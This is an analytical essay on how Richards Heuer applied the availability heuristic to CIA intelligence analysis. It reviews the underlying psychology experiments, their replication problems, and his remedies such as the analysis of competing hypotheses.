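# Richards Heuer on the availability heuristic in intelligence analysis

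## Heuer's book and the psychology behind it

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily instances of it come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named it in *Availability* (1973). Richards J. Heuer Jr., an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), later applied it to intelligence analysis, the work of using incomplete and sometimes deceptive reports to estimate what a foreign government or group is doing and will do next. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Heuer called the shortcut the "availability rule" and warned that it leads people astray in predictable ways. He gave it about three pages in a book of fourteen chapters. His warning rests on laboratory experiments, so its strength depends on what they found and on whether trained analysts think like the people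 who took part.

### From operations to analysis

Heuer studied philosophy at Williams College, and in 1951 the CIA recruited him out of graduate school at Berkeley. He spent the next 24 years in the Directorate of Operations, the agency's clandestine side. In 1975 he moved to the Directorate of Intelligence, where the analysts work. He headed the methodology unit of its political analysis office when he retired in 1979.

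A dispute over a defector was a major reason for the move. Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB officer, claimed to know from the inside that the Soviet Union had played no part in President Kennedy's assassination, and CIA officers argued for a decade over whether the KGB had sent him to deceive them. Heuer feared that his own position in the affair would block his advancement in operations. The case also bothered him intellectually. The former CIA analyst James Bruce recounts in the CIA's obituary, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, that Heuer at first found a thousand-page brief against Nosenko persuasive, but later accepted the brief defending Nosenko. He concluded that both sides had selected evidence to suit their case, as lawyers do, and he began to ask how the mind gets from evidence to a conclusion.

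Heuer's book collects, with some updating, articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. He read the research in cognitive psychology, chose the experiments that seemed most relevant to intelligence work, and put the technical reports into language an analyst could use. He conceded that psychologists "may complain of oversimplification."

Jack Davis, a CIA veteran who taught analysis and wrote the book's introduction, draws three central claims from it. The first is that the mind copes poorly with uncertainty, whether natural or created by an adversary's deception. The second is that knowing about one's biases does little, by itself, to help. The third is that tools that force an analyst to structure information, challenge assumptions and explore other interpretations can improve the analysis substantially. The availability rule is part of Heuer's argument for the first claim.

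### The rule and its two cues

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, illustrate the idea with eyesight, and Heuer borrows the example. People judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. That usually works, since distant things do look blurrier, but people overestimate distances on hazy days and underestimate them on very clear ones.

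Heuer calls this kind of error a cognitive bias, meaning a consistent, predictable mistake caused by the mind's simplified ways of processing information. He distinguishes it from bias that comes from culture, organizational loyalty or self-interest, so an analyst with no stake in the answer can still make such a mistake.

In chapter 12 Heuer explains that "availability" covers both retrievability from memory and imaginability, which is how easily a person can picture an event that has not happened. He says that people judge an event's probability, without noticing, by how easily they can imagine relevant instances and how many such events they can easily remember.

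Heuer regards the rule as often reasonable. People can normally recall more instances of frequent events than of rare ones, and likely events are usually easier to imagine than unlikely ones. Someone who estimates the chance of a promotion by thinking of colleagues in similar jobs who were promoted is using sensible evidence. The rule becomes unreliable when an event is easy to recall for reasons other than its frequency, such as how recent or vivid it was.

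### What Tversky and Kahneman found

Heuer's main source on availability is the 1973 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. They start from what they call perhaps the oldest law of memory, that repetition strengthens the association between two things. People who use the availability heuristic reason in the other direction, inferring from an association that feels strong that it was repeated often. To do this, they need to sense how much they could recall without actually recalling it, and the paper shows that they can. Given seven seconds, 28 participants estimated how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of other categories they could list in two minutes. Across sixteen categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the average number that people listed.

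In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of words in English text. All five are more common in third position. A typical text contains about twice as many words with K third as with K first, but words that start with K are much easier to think of. Of the 152 people, 105 picked the first position for most of the letters, and the median guess was that the first position was twice as common. In a variant of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

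In another experiment, participants heard a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 participants who judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other participants tried to write down the names, and recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 very famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

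The effect also appears when people have to construct instances instead of remembering them. Participants looked at two grids of X's, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two, and estimated how many different paths ran from top to bottom through one X in each row. Both grids have 512 paths (8³ = 2⁹), but 46 of 54 people saw more in the wide grid, where the short, distinct paths are easy to picture. The median estimates were 40 for the wide grid and 18 for the narrow one.

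In all ten studies in the paper, somebody can count the instances and say who was right, which is seldom possible with intelligence questions. In the last section, Tversky and Kahneman suggest that some events seem so unlike anything before them that people do not consult the past at all. Instead, people construct a scenario that leads from the present to the outcome, and use its plausibility, or the effort of producing it, as a clue to how likely the outcome is. If no scenario comes to mind, the event seems close to impossible.

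Heuer quotes this passage at length. It is the part of the paper closest to an analyst's daily work, but it is supported by the least evidence. The authors say their aim in it is to "speculate about expected sources of bias" and to sketch directions for research.

### Ease or amount?

The result of the famous-names experiment has two possible explanations, because people recall famous names more easily and also recall about 50 percent more of them. A listener who decided that the list contained more women may have judged by how easily she recalled the women's names. Or she may have recalled twelve women and eight men and chosen the larger group. If the second explanation is right, the heuristic is much less interesting, because people always judge from what comes to mind.

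Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, found a way to separate how many examples people recall from how easily they recall them. They asked people to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Pretests had indicated that most people could comfortably produce eight or nine examples but struggled beyond ten. The people who described twelve occasions therefore had more evidence of their assertiveness but found it harder to recall.

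In the first experiment, with 40 students, those who listed six assertive acts rated their assertiveness at 6.3 on a ten-point scale, and those who listed twelve rated it at 5.2. Students who listed unassertive acts showed the reverse, with ratings of 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. This pattern fell just short of conventional statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students reproduced it more firmly. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers and found that students asked for twelve examples had not padded their lists with weak ones.

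The third experiment, with 78 students, tested the effect of how easy or hard recall felt. All the students listened to meditation music while writing, and the experimenters said that the music made certain memories easier to recall. This claim gave some students, but not others, an explanation for the ease or difficulty they felt.

| Average self-rated assertiveness (1 to 9) | Six examples | Twelve examples |
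|---|---|---|
| Assertive acts, music does not explain the feeling | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Unassertive acts, music does not explain the feeling | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Assertive acts, music explains the feeling | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Unassertive acts, music explains the feeling | 5.1 | 4.0 |

When people could blame the music for the difficulty of recall, the pattern reversed, and those who recalled more examples of assertiveness rated themselves as more assertive. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people treat how easy recall feels as information, unless something discredits it. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) wrote more generally that a recall task provides two kinds of information, what people recall and how easily they recall it, and that the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

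Rating one's own character differs from judging how often something happens. A small follow-up, *The availability heuristic revisited*, tested frequency estimates in 28 undergraduates. Their estimates were lowest when they believed that an irrelevant factor had helped their recall, and highest when they believed that it had hindered their recall.

Many laboratories then used the few-or-many method. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) pooled 263 studies from 142 papers. In experiments built like the original, the average correlation between the number of examples requested and the final judgment was 0.25, so the request accounts for roughly 6 percent of the variation in people's answers. Unpublished studies showed smaller effects than published ones. Correcting for that tendency lowered the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the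 correction method.

Using the studies that had measured the feeling of ease, they also estimated that a third to a half of the effect was due to that feeling. The number of examples cannot explain the rest, because it would push judgments the other way. One possible explanation is that people who strain to find a twelfth example of assertiveness start thinking of times when they were timid.

Larger and stricter tests have given the effect less support. David Yeager and colleagues reran a set of psychology experiments on a large, nationally representative sample, and only the assertiveness study failed to replicate, according to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021). Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated that study in 2021 with 661 people and found no effect on assertiveness ratings. In three further studies, each with more than 300 participants,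 they found that ease of recall did not change eyewitnesses' confidence either. In *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm tested whether ease of recall affects how much people come to like things they have seen paired with pleasant images. In two preregistered experiments, with plans fixed in advance, the number of items requested changed how easy recall felt but did not directly change the liking.

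These failures are hard to dismiss, because the meta-analysis draws mostly on small studies and its results are sensitive to the few large ones. Under a method that gives large samples their full weight, the correlation is 0.14 with Yeager's data and 0.24 without. On present evidence, the feeling of ease has a small effect on judgment at best, and the original assertiveness result does not reliably demonstrate it.

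Heuer's section on availability cites nothing later than 1978, and he does not discuss whether people judge frequency by how easily instances come to mind or by how many they recall. He ties ease to imagining and number to remembering, but in the next sentence he writes of how *easily* people "recall or imagine" instances. The cue he ties to memory, the number of instances, holds up fairly well in later research. The letter and name experiments still show that people misjudge frequency when the instances they recall are a skewed sample, whether they rely on the feeling of ease or on the instances themselves.

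The failed replications matter more for claims about the ease of imagining. A person who imagines an unprecedented event has no remembered cases to count, so they must judge its likelihood by how easily they imagined it or how plausible the result seems. The replications do not refute this, because they asked people to recall things, not to imagine a future event. But they do remove some of the support that research on memory might have given Heuer's account of scenarios.

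### From the laboratory to the analyst

In chapter 9, Heuer addresses the objection that laboratory results might not apply to people who estimate probabilities for a living. He writes that the participants in most of the experiments he relies on were experts in their field: physicians, stock market analysts, horserace handicappers, chess masters, research directors and professional psychologists. Most of the tasks resembled judgments that such people make at work. Classes of CIA analysts found the ideas "relevant and enlightening," and Heuer repeated some of the simpler experiments with military officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, though he gives no figures for those trials. He accepts that applying laboratory results to the workplace may introduce some error, and notes that the experiments measure tendencies in groups and cannot predict how any particular analyst will think.

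The claim about experts does not fit the availability research well. Tversky and Kahneman recruited participants for the letter experiment through the University of Oregon's student newspaper and for the famous-names experiment through Stanford's. Several of their other studies used Israeli high-school students. In a footnote, they wrote that they knew "of no reason to believe" that political analysts or stockbrokers would be less prone to such biases, but they had not tested this expectation.

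Heuer is more candid in chapter 13, on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. "Unfortunately," he writes, the participants in the published experiments were students and not members of the intelligence community. He argues that the results still apply to analysts because they concern basic mental processes and because experts, including intelligence analysts, had shown the same pattern in similar tests. He cites no study for the claim about experts. He also tried his own check, asking several analysts who had once put numbers on their forecasts to recall those numbers after the outcomes were known. He says the conditions were "far from ideal" and the results were not clear-cut, though they tended to agree with the published experiments.

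Heuer thinks analysts may be less susceptible than other people to the availability heuristic in particular, since they weigh all the available information and do not make quick and easy inferences. Weingarten and Hutchinson offer some indirect support. They found that the ease-of-retrieval effect shrank when experimenters induced people to think harder, and that it was smaller among people with settled views, among whom they counted participants with expertise. Heuer expects analysts to be tempted by the heuristic mainly when they make fast, gut judgments. He expects policymakers and journalists to be tempted more, because they lack the time or access to go into detail.

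## How availability distorts judgments of likelihood and cause

### Recall

In chapter 12 Heuer lists four things that make an event easier to recall: how recently it happened, whether the person recalling it was involved, whether it had vivid details, and how important it seemed at the time. None of them changes how often such events happen. People who judge likelihood by ease of recall therefore tend to overestimate the likelihood of events with these qualities and underestimate the likelihood of events without them.

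One of Heuer's examples concerns Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow until his arrest in 1994. Heuer asks readers who would see the greater risk of betrayal by an insider, an officer who knew Ames or one who never knew a traitor. Both work for the same agency and face the same risk. Heuer gives no survey of officers, so the example illustrates the rule but doesn't test it.

Research on causes of death provides firmer evidence. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judged how often 41 causes of death occur. Participants usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but they made large errors within that range. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide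 killed as many people as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many.

These errors matched newspaper coverage. Two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. With the true death rates held constant, people's estimates correlated with the number of deaths reported at 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. The researchers warn that people's beliefs could also influence coverage, since newspapers may cover what people already think is important.

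In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981) suggests that vivid memories of the Second World War biased Soviet assessments of whether Germany might become a military threat again. He concedes, however, that it is difficult to show that a cognitive bias was the main cause of any particular historical misjudgment. The Soviet leaders may have had other reasons to worry about Germany.

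Heuer also argues in chapter 10 that vivid information, meaning information that is concrete, personal or sensory, influences people more than its value as evidence warrants. A car buyer who overhears a stranger complaining about a Volvo may give the complaint as much weight as published repair statistics, though it adds only one car to the sample. This claim is broader than the availability rule because it also covers how people weigh evidence that is in front of them. The two overlap because people remember vivid information better.

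Heuer illustrates the influence of vividness with doctors' smoking habits, drawing on a book by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. All the doctors knew the statistics linking smoking to cancer, but radiologists who examined lung X-rays every day had the lowest smoking rate. Doctors who diagnosed and treated lung cancer were also unlikely to smoke. The further a doctor's specialty was from the lungs, the more likely the doctor was to have kept smoking. Heuer concludes that vivid experience influenced doctors more than valid statistics did.

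The pattern fits his explanation, but the doctors were not randomly assigned to their specialties. Smokers may have avoided chest medicine, or chest doctors may have put more pressure on one another to quit. Doctors can also judge the risk correctly and smoke anyway, so their smoking rates don't directly show how they judged it.

### Imagination

When an event has no precedent, people judge its likelihood by how easily they can imagine it, which depends heavily on their own experience. Heuer writes that the breakup of the Soviet Union was hard to imagine because it was so foreign to the experience of the previous 50 years. When he wrote, a return to Communist rule in Russia was easier to imagine, partly because people still remembered the old regime vividly. He doubts that such memories are a sound basis for estimating how likely a return is.

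Past events can also provide a ready-made scenario. In the early years of US involvement in Vietnam, policymakers had to imagine what would happen if they did or did not send troops. Heuer says that the failure to stop Hitler through appeasement and the successful intervention in Korea strongly influenced them.

In chapter 4, Heuer describes how historical analogies mislead. People notice that a current situation resembles a past one in some respects, then fill gaps in their knowledge by assuming it matches in others. The historian Ernest May, whom Heuer cites, found that policymakers usually settle on the first analogy they think of, without looking for other precedents or asking how the one they chose might mislead them.

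May also found that US policymakers tend to choose policies suited to the previous generation's circumstances. In the 1930s they followed a policy of isolation that would have kept the country out of the First World War but did not prevent the Second. Vietnam later became a ready analogy, and some cited it to argue against fighting the Gulf War, although the terrain in Kuwait and Iraq favored US forces far more than Vietnam's had.

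May's description closely resembles the availability rule, though Heuer does not use the term in chapter 4. The description is not conclusive evidence for the rule, because leaders can also cite a famous precedent to justify a decision they reached on other grounds.

Heuer argues that analysis itself can distort judgment. When analysts construct a detailed scenario for an event, the event becomes easier to imagine and so seems more probable. He says that CIA analysts who used techniques for exploring unlikely possibilities usually ended up taking those possibilities "a little more seriously." He also cites an experimental paper.

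Carroll (1978) described two experiments in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had previously won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted.

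Some participants also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but their predictions did not differ from those of participants who had only imagined it. Earlier researchers thought that explaining an event made it seem more likely by creating causal connections. Carroll's results suggest that imagining the event is enough to produce this effect.

Imagining a Carter victory gave students no new evidence about the election, so the experiment supports Heuer's basic claim. But the support is limited, because the effect did not extend to the football team's record and the samples were about as small as those in the ease-of-recall studies that later failed to replicate. The students also imagined possibilities that were already familiar, whereas analysts often build scenarios for events they had barely considered. In those cases, a higher estimate might correct an earlier oversight.

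Public debate may have a similar effect. Slovic and colleagues argue that merely discussing an improbable hazard can make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. They cite recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Leading scientists publicized a remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms, but soon regretted it because the most frightening scenarios got the most attention.

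### Detail and omission

Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing, but it makes the scenario less likely. Elsewhere in chapter 12, Heuer shows this with a scenario of three events, each 70 percent likely. The chance that all three happen is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. Adding a fourth event at 70 percent lowers it to 24 percent.

Heuer thinks people misjudge how likely a scenario is because they treat its probable events as if they had already happened, or because they roughly average the events' probabilities. Averaging is especially misleading when someone adds a very plausible detail, because the average goes up while the scenario's true probability goes down.

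| Events in the scenario | Average probability | Probability that all happen |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 70% | 70% | 34% |
| Four at 70% | 70% | 24% |
| Three at 70%, one at 90% | 75% | 31% |

Heuer doesn't mention that the multiplication works only if each percentage is the chance of that event given that the earlier events have happened. If an analyst estimates each event's chance separately, and the events tend to happen together, multiplying the estimates gives too low a figure.

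The probability of a scenario also differs from the probability of its outcome. The four events in an analyst's scenario might bring down a government, but so might other events that the analyst never considered. People can therefore overestimate the likelihood of the scenario they have in mind and underestimate that of the alternatives.

The best evidence for neglect of the alternatives comes from research on fault trees, diagrams that list everything that could go wrong with a system. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed some participants a fault tree for a car that will not start, with six specific branches, such as battery and ignition problems, and a seventh for "all other problems." Other participants saw a version with three of the specific branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. People who saw the shorter tree should have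 counted all the failures from the missing branches under "all other problems."

Slovic and colleagues report that when one group of students saw a shortened tree of reasons a car might not start, the share of failures they assigned to "other" should have risen from 7.8 to 46.8 percent to cover the omitted causes, but it only doubled. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely.

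Heuer describes this research in chapter 10 as an example of how people overlook missing evidence, and does not mention the availability rule. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, later tested whether availability caused the error. They found that it was a broad cause, and that ambiguity about which causes belonged in which category made the error worse. They also tested whether people underestimated the "other" category because they trusted the diagram to be complete, and found no sign of this.

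### Seeing causes that are not there

When two things often occur together, people tend to infer that one causes the other. In chapter 11, Heuer warns that people are poor at judging whether two things are related at all. An illusory correlation is a perceived relationship that the full set of cases does not support.

His main example is an experiment that the psychologist Jan Smedslund published in 1963. Participants, whom Heuer calls nurses and a later account calls nursing students, looked through 100 cards, each representing a patient. They had to judge whether a particular symptom was related to a particular disease. In one version, the cards were divided as follows:

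| | Symptom present | Symptom absent |
|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 25 | 25 |
| Disease absent | 25 | 25 |

Half of the patients with the symptom had the disease, as did half of those without it, so the symptom was useless for diagnosis. Yet 18 of 19 participants saw at least a weak relationship. More than half relied only on the number of patients who had both the symptom and the disease. According to Heuer, none of the 86 participants across the various versions understood that they needed all four numbers.

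Heuer's own method for using the four numbers is wrong, however. He says that a correlation depends on the ratio between the sums of the two diagonals, so that a large majority of cases along either diagonal means a strong relationship. Smedslund defined correlation in a similar way. The following numbers show the problem:

| | Symptom present | Symptom absent |
|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 81 | 9 |
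| Disease absent | 9 | 1 |

The symptom and the disease are not correlated in this table. Of the 90 patients with the symptom, 81 have the disease, as do 9 of the 10 patients without it, so both rates are 90 percent. Heuer's method would still treat the relationship as strong, because one diagonal adds up to 82 and the other to 18.

Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, explained this flaw decades before Heuer's book came out. They measured a relationship by the difference between the two rates. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of patients with the symptom who do and do not have the disease, and *c* and *d* are the same numbers for patients without the symptom, the difference is:

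*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *c*/(*c* + *d*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*))

In the second table, *ad* and *bc* are both 81, so the result is zero. Comparing the diagonal sums works only if at least one of the two variables is evenly split, as both are in the first table.

Later research also qualifies Heuer's claim that people have no intuitive grasp of correlation. When researchers reran Smedslund's main experiment in 1998, participants clearly distinguished sets of cards with the same number of joint cases but different correlations. *“The Concept of Correlation in Adults” Comes of Age* (2020) notes that people's judgments also depend on their expectations, the numbers in each cell and how they see the data. *Perception of Correlation Reexamined* suggests that the error may be stronger when each variable is either present or absent. Many intelligence questions have this form, including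 whether an adversary is using deception.

Heuer applies the four-cell table to the theory that deception is most likely when the stakes are high. Famous examples such as Pearl Harbor and the Normandy landings come easily to mind. The researcher Barton Whaley collected 68 cases of surprise or deception in strategic military operations between 1914 and 1968, and Heuer assumes, for the sake of argument, that all 68 involved deception. Whaley also roughly estimated that one-third to one-half of major strategic operations involved neither surprise nor deception, and Heuer uses this to derive a figure of 35 cases without deception.

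| | High stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 68 | Unknown |
| No deception | About 35 | Unknown |

On these figures, deception occurred in about two-thirds of the high-stakes cases. Heuer concludes that the theory may be right but that the data cannot establish it, because deception might be just as common, or more common, when the stakes are low. The second column, for low-stakes cases, is difficult to fill in because such situations are almost unlimited in number and hard to define.

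Memory makes the problem worse. Heuer writes that people remember things that happened better than things that did not, and cases that support a theory better than cases that contradict it. They also remember recent events, important events and events they took part in. These are largely the factors he lists under the availability rule in chapter 12, though he does not use the word "availability" here. Heuer makes the connection himself in his 1981 article, where he writes that availability may lead people to think deception is more common than it is. He adds that a feeling that "it can't happen to me" may offset this.

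Tversky and Kahneman also connect availability with mistaken beliefs about correlation. They describe a clinician who remembers suicidal patients better than depressed patients who never attempted suicide. The clinician notices that nearly all the suicidal patients were depressed, and wrongly concludes that a severely depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide. Similarly, an analyst who remembers famous deceptions, and notices that the stakes were high in all of them, can wrongly conclude that deception is likely whenever the stakes are high.

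Loren and Jean Chapman showed people invented clinical cases. Participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn people with peculiar eyes, in line with a common association between suspicion and eyes. This illusory correlation persisted even when the true correlation was negative. To explain it, Tversky and Kahneman propose that people mistake a strong mental association for a memory of having often seen two things together. In their own test with pairs of personality traits, participants judged related pairs to be more frequent than unrelated ones, but the bias was slight and the judgments were generally accurate.

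Availability therefore explains only part of the problem. It affects which cases people remember and how often they think two things occurred together. Many of Smedslund's participants did not realize that cases in which the two things did not occur together also mattered, which is a different mistake that even an analyst with a perfect memory could make.

People can also keep believing a causal explanation after the evidence for it has been discredited. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received feedback that had nothing to do with their performance. Even after the experimenters revealed this, participants kept their impressions of how well they had done. Heuer suggests, as a "somewhat speculative" explanation, that participants had thought of causes for their supposed success or failure, and that these causes still came easily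 to mind. He thinks a source's reports may similarly continue to influence intelligence officers after their service learns that the source was under enemy control.

### Are analysts less susceptible?

Heuer has some reason to suggest that analysts are less prone to the availability bias than policymakers and journalists. Analysts usually know more history, and he argues in chapter 4 that knowing many precedents makes a person more likely to find a suitable one, while knowing them in depth makes a person more likely to see how they differ from the present.

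The evidence on other experts is less encouraging. The doctors' smoking habits suggest that understanding statistics does not stop people from giving too much weight to personal experience, but this evidence is weak because the habits have other possible explanations. The fault-tree study is more useful because it tested professional mechanics on their own subject. Heuer reports that they increased the "other" category by only half as much as they should have, and that the error was "much greater" among people who were not mechanics. But Slovic and colleagues, who include all three of the original researchers, write that the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, were "almost as insensitive" to the missing branches as other people.

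In a footnote to his 1981 article, Heuer says he successfully replicated several experiments on cognitive biases with groups of intelligence analysts, in small, informal classroom demonstrations. He gives no results and does not say whether any concerned availability. The demonstrations suggest that analysts are not immune to cognitive biases in general, but they cannot show whether analysts are less susceptible than policymakers.

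Specialized work may strengthen the bias. In the same article, Heuer predicts that staff in watch offices, which look out for signs of events such as an impending attack, will overestimate the chance of these events. The staff have learned the warning signs and rehearsed the scenarios, so the events come to mind easily. An enemy could exploit the bias by provoking several false alarms before a real attack, so that the staff remember them and doubt the next warning.

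Expertise can also make unfamiliar events harder to accept. Jack Davis describes this "paradox of expertise" in an essay that Bruce (2016) republished in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. One senior analyst who had misjudged the events of 1989 in Eastern Europe described a "nearly perfect correlation" between the depth of analysts' expertise and how long they took to see what was happening. On November 9, CIA experts were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why the Berlin Wall was unlikely to fall soon when an aide urged him to turn on the television.

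Davis blames mind-set, an analyst's mental model of how a country or issue usually works. He also cautions that anecdotes are no substitute for controlled experiments. Heuer gives a similar explanation for the failure to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran. Specialists assumed that an authoritarian ruler with loyal security forces would use them if necessary and could not be overthrown by popular protest. They may have found a revolution hard to imagine, but they also had a theoretical reason to dismiss it.

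Heuer's argument that evaluating all the available information protects analysts is therefore only partly convincing. Careful review can stop one memorable case from outweighing many others, but it gives less protection against causes and outcomes that nobody has listed, as the mechanics' mistakes show. None of these studies tested his comparison, which would require giving analysts, policymakers and journalists the same judgments to make.

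## Heuer's remedies and the evidence on them

Heuer offers only one remedy for the availability rule itself. In chapter 12, he writes that analysts who notice they are using the rule should treat this as a "caution flag." They should then identify the variables that will decide the outcome and assess how strong each one is and how they interact.

Heuer's advice works only if analysts notice when they are relying on availability, and he gives reasons to doubt that they will. He says in the same section that people use the availability rule's cues unconsciously. In chapter 9 he compares cognitive biases to optical illusions, which still fool people who know exactly how they work. Later in chapter 12 he says that biases persist in experiments even after researchers warn participants about them and tell them to compensate.

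The advice can still be useful if the warning prompts an analyst to switch methods. A person who knows about an optical illusion still sees it, but can measure the lines with a ruler. An analyst likewise needs another method to use, and Heuer's section on availability does not explain how to weigh or combine the variables. The procedures are in other chapters.

### Tools for particular errors

To counter vividness, Heuer recommends in chapter 10 that analysts give little weight to anecdotes unless they know them to be typical, and perhaps none if they can get aggregate data from a better sample. The advice works only where someone has counted the cases, which is rare for events such as coups.

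To counter selective memory, Heuer tells analysts in chapter 11 to think about all four cells of the table when they judge whether two things are related. He does not expect a statistical analysis for every judgment, since analysts seldom have the data or the time. Even an empty cell is useful, because it shows an analyst how little evidence supports a theory. But an analyst who fills the cells from memory reintroduces the original bias.

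For gaps in the evidence, Heuer advises analysts to list the relevant variables on which they have no information, consider what state each might be in, and adjust their confidence. He also advises them to ask whether the lack of information is normal or a sign that something unusual is happening. But the list covers only the gaps an analyst thinks of, and the mechanics who saw the shortened fault tree failed to account for causes they did not think of.

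Chapter 6 has exercises for outcomes that are hard to imagine. In "thinking backwards," analysts assume that an unexpected event has happened and work out what must have happened six months or a year earlier to make it possible, then what must have come before that, until they reach the present. Heuer recommends this for unlikely events with serious consequences, such as the overthrow of the Saudi monarchy. In the "crystal ball" exercise, analysts imagine that a perfect source has told them one of their assumptions is wrong, and explain how that could be. If they find a plausible explanation, the assumption needs to be re-examined.

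Heuer also advises people to collect as many ideas as possible before they evaluate any, because the first ideas to come to mind are usually the most conventional. He reports no test of whether any of these exercises makes forecasts more accurate.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The most elaborate tool in the book is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer devised for especially difficult problems and explains in chapter 8. Analysts commonly pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop looking if it does, although the same evidence may fit other answers equally well. To break this habit, Heuer has them write down several hypotheses and compare each item of evidence with all of them.

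In Heuer's example, set in 1993, the question is whether Iraq will retaliate for the US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. He invented the evidence as an illustration, and a few of his items are enough to show the method. A plus means that an item is consistent with the hypothesis, a minus that it is inconsistent, and a double minus that it is strongly inconsistent.

| | No retaliation | Minor terrorist attacks | Major terrorist attack |
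|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein says he will not retaliate | + | + | + |
| Iraq would not want to provoke another US attack (assumption) | + | + | − |
| Iraq broadcasts more radio messages to its agents | − | + | + |
| Failing to retaliate would mean an unacceptable loss of face (assumption) | − − | + | + |

The procedure has eight steps:

1. Identify the hypotheses, preferably in a group of people with different perspectives. Analysts should keep a hypothesis that merely lacks evidence, and drop it only if there is evidence against it.
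2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that analysts would expect to see but have not seen.
3. Fill in the matrix one row at a time, to find out which items help to distinguish between the hypotheses. Saddam's statement does not help, because he might say the same thing whatever he was planning.
4. Refine the matrix. Analysts reword or add hypotheses and remove items that do not distinguish between them, such as Saddam's statement.
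5. Work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. If a double minus counts as two, "no retaliation" has three minuses, "major attack" has one and "minor attacks" has none, so minor attacks seem most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items. Without the assumption about loss of face, "no retaliation" would have one minus, the same as "major attack."
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not only the leading one.
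8. Name future events that would show that the situation is taking a different course.

The first two steps do the most to counter availability, since they make analysts look for explanations and missing evidence that did not come to mind. But analysts can list only the hypotheses that someone thinks of. Heuer cites research showing that people are poor at thinking of hypotheses, so he recommends using a group.

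The scoring in step 5 has drawn the most criticism. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) describe a hypothesis with four items of evidence strongly in its favor and one strongly against it, and a rival with one item weakly in favor, one weakly against and three neutral. ACH ranks the rival first because it scores each hypothesis only on the evidence against it.

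Mandel and his colleagues suspect that this rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about refutation. A single contrary report seldom refutes the claim that a country is building a bomb, unlike a single black swan, which does refute the claim that all swans are white. They also object that ACH doesn't require analysts to consider base rates. Heuer was more cautious about the scoring than some of his followers. He called the count of minuses "only a rough ranking" and wrote that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision.

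### When scenarios inflate probabilities

The crystal ball, thinking backwards and ACH all require analysts to spend time on possibilities that seem unlikely. Heuer himself wrote that doing so makes those possibilities seem more likely, and Carroll found the same effect in an experiment on imagined election results. The tools may therefore reduce one error caused by availability and introduce another.

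Heuer did not see this as a defect. He writes in chapter 8 that analysts who use ACH commonly give more weight to the alternatives and become less confident of what they thought they knew, and that their new uncertainty may be accurate. His example is India's nuclear tests of 1998. US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Most analysts apparently assumed that the threat of sanctions would deter the new Indian government, although it had campaigned partly on a promise to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. Heuer argues that using ACH would have required them to consider the possibility that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations, in which case the absence of visible signs would prove little.

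A higher estimate may well correct for analysts' earlier neglect of a possibility, but Heuer knew how the Indian case ended when he chose it. A case in which the neglected possibility came true cannot show how often the same exercise would lead analysts to take a false alarm seriously.

The procedures also do not show when the correction has gone far enough. Suppose an analyst spends an afternoon thinking backwards from a coup, and her estimate of its likelihood rises from 2 to 15 percent. She has received no new reports, and the exercise might have raised her estimate just as much whether the right figure was 3 percent or 30.

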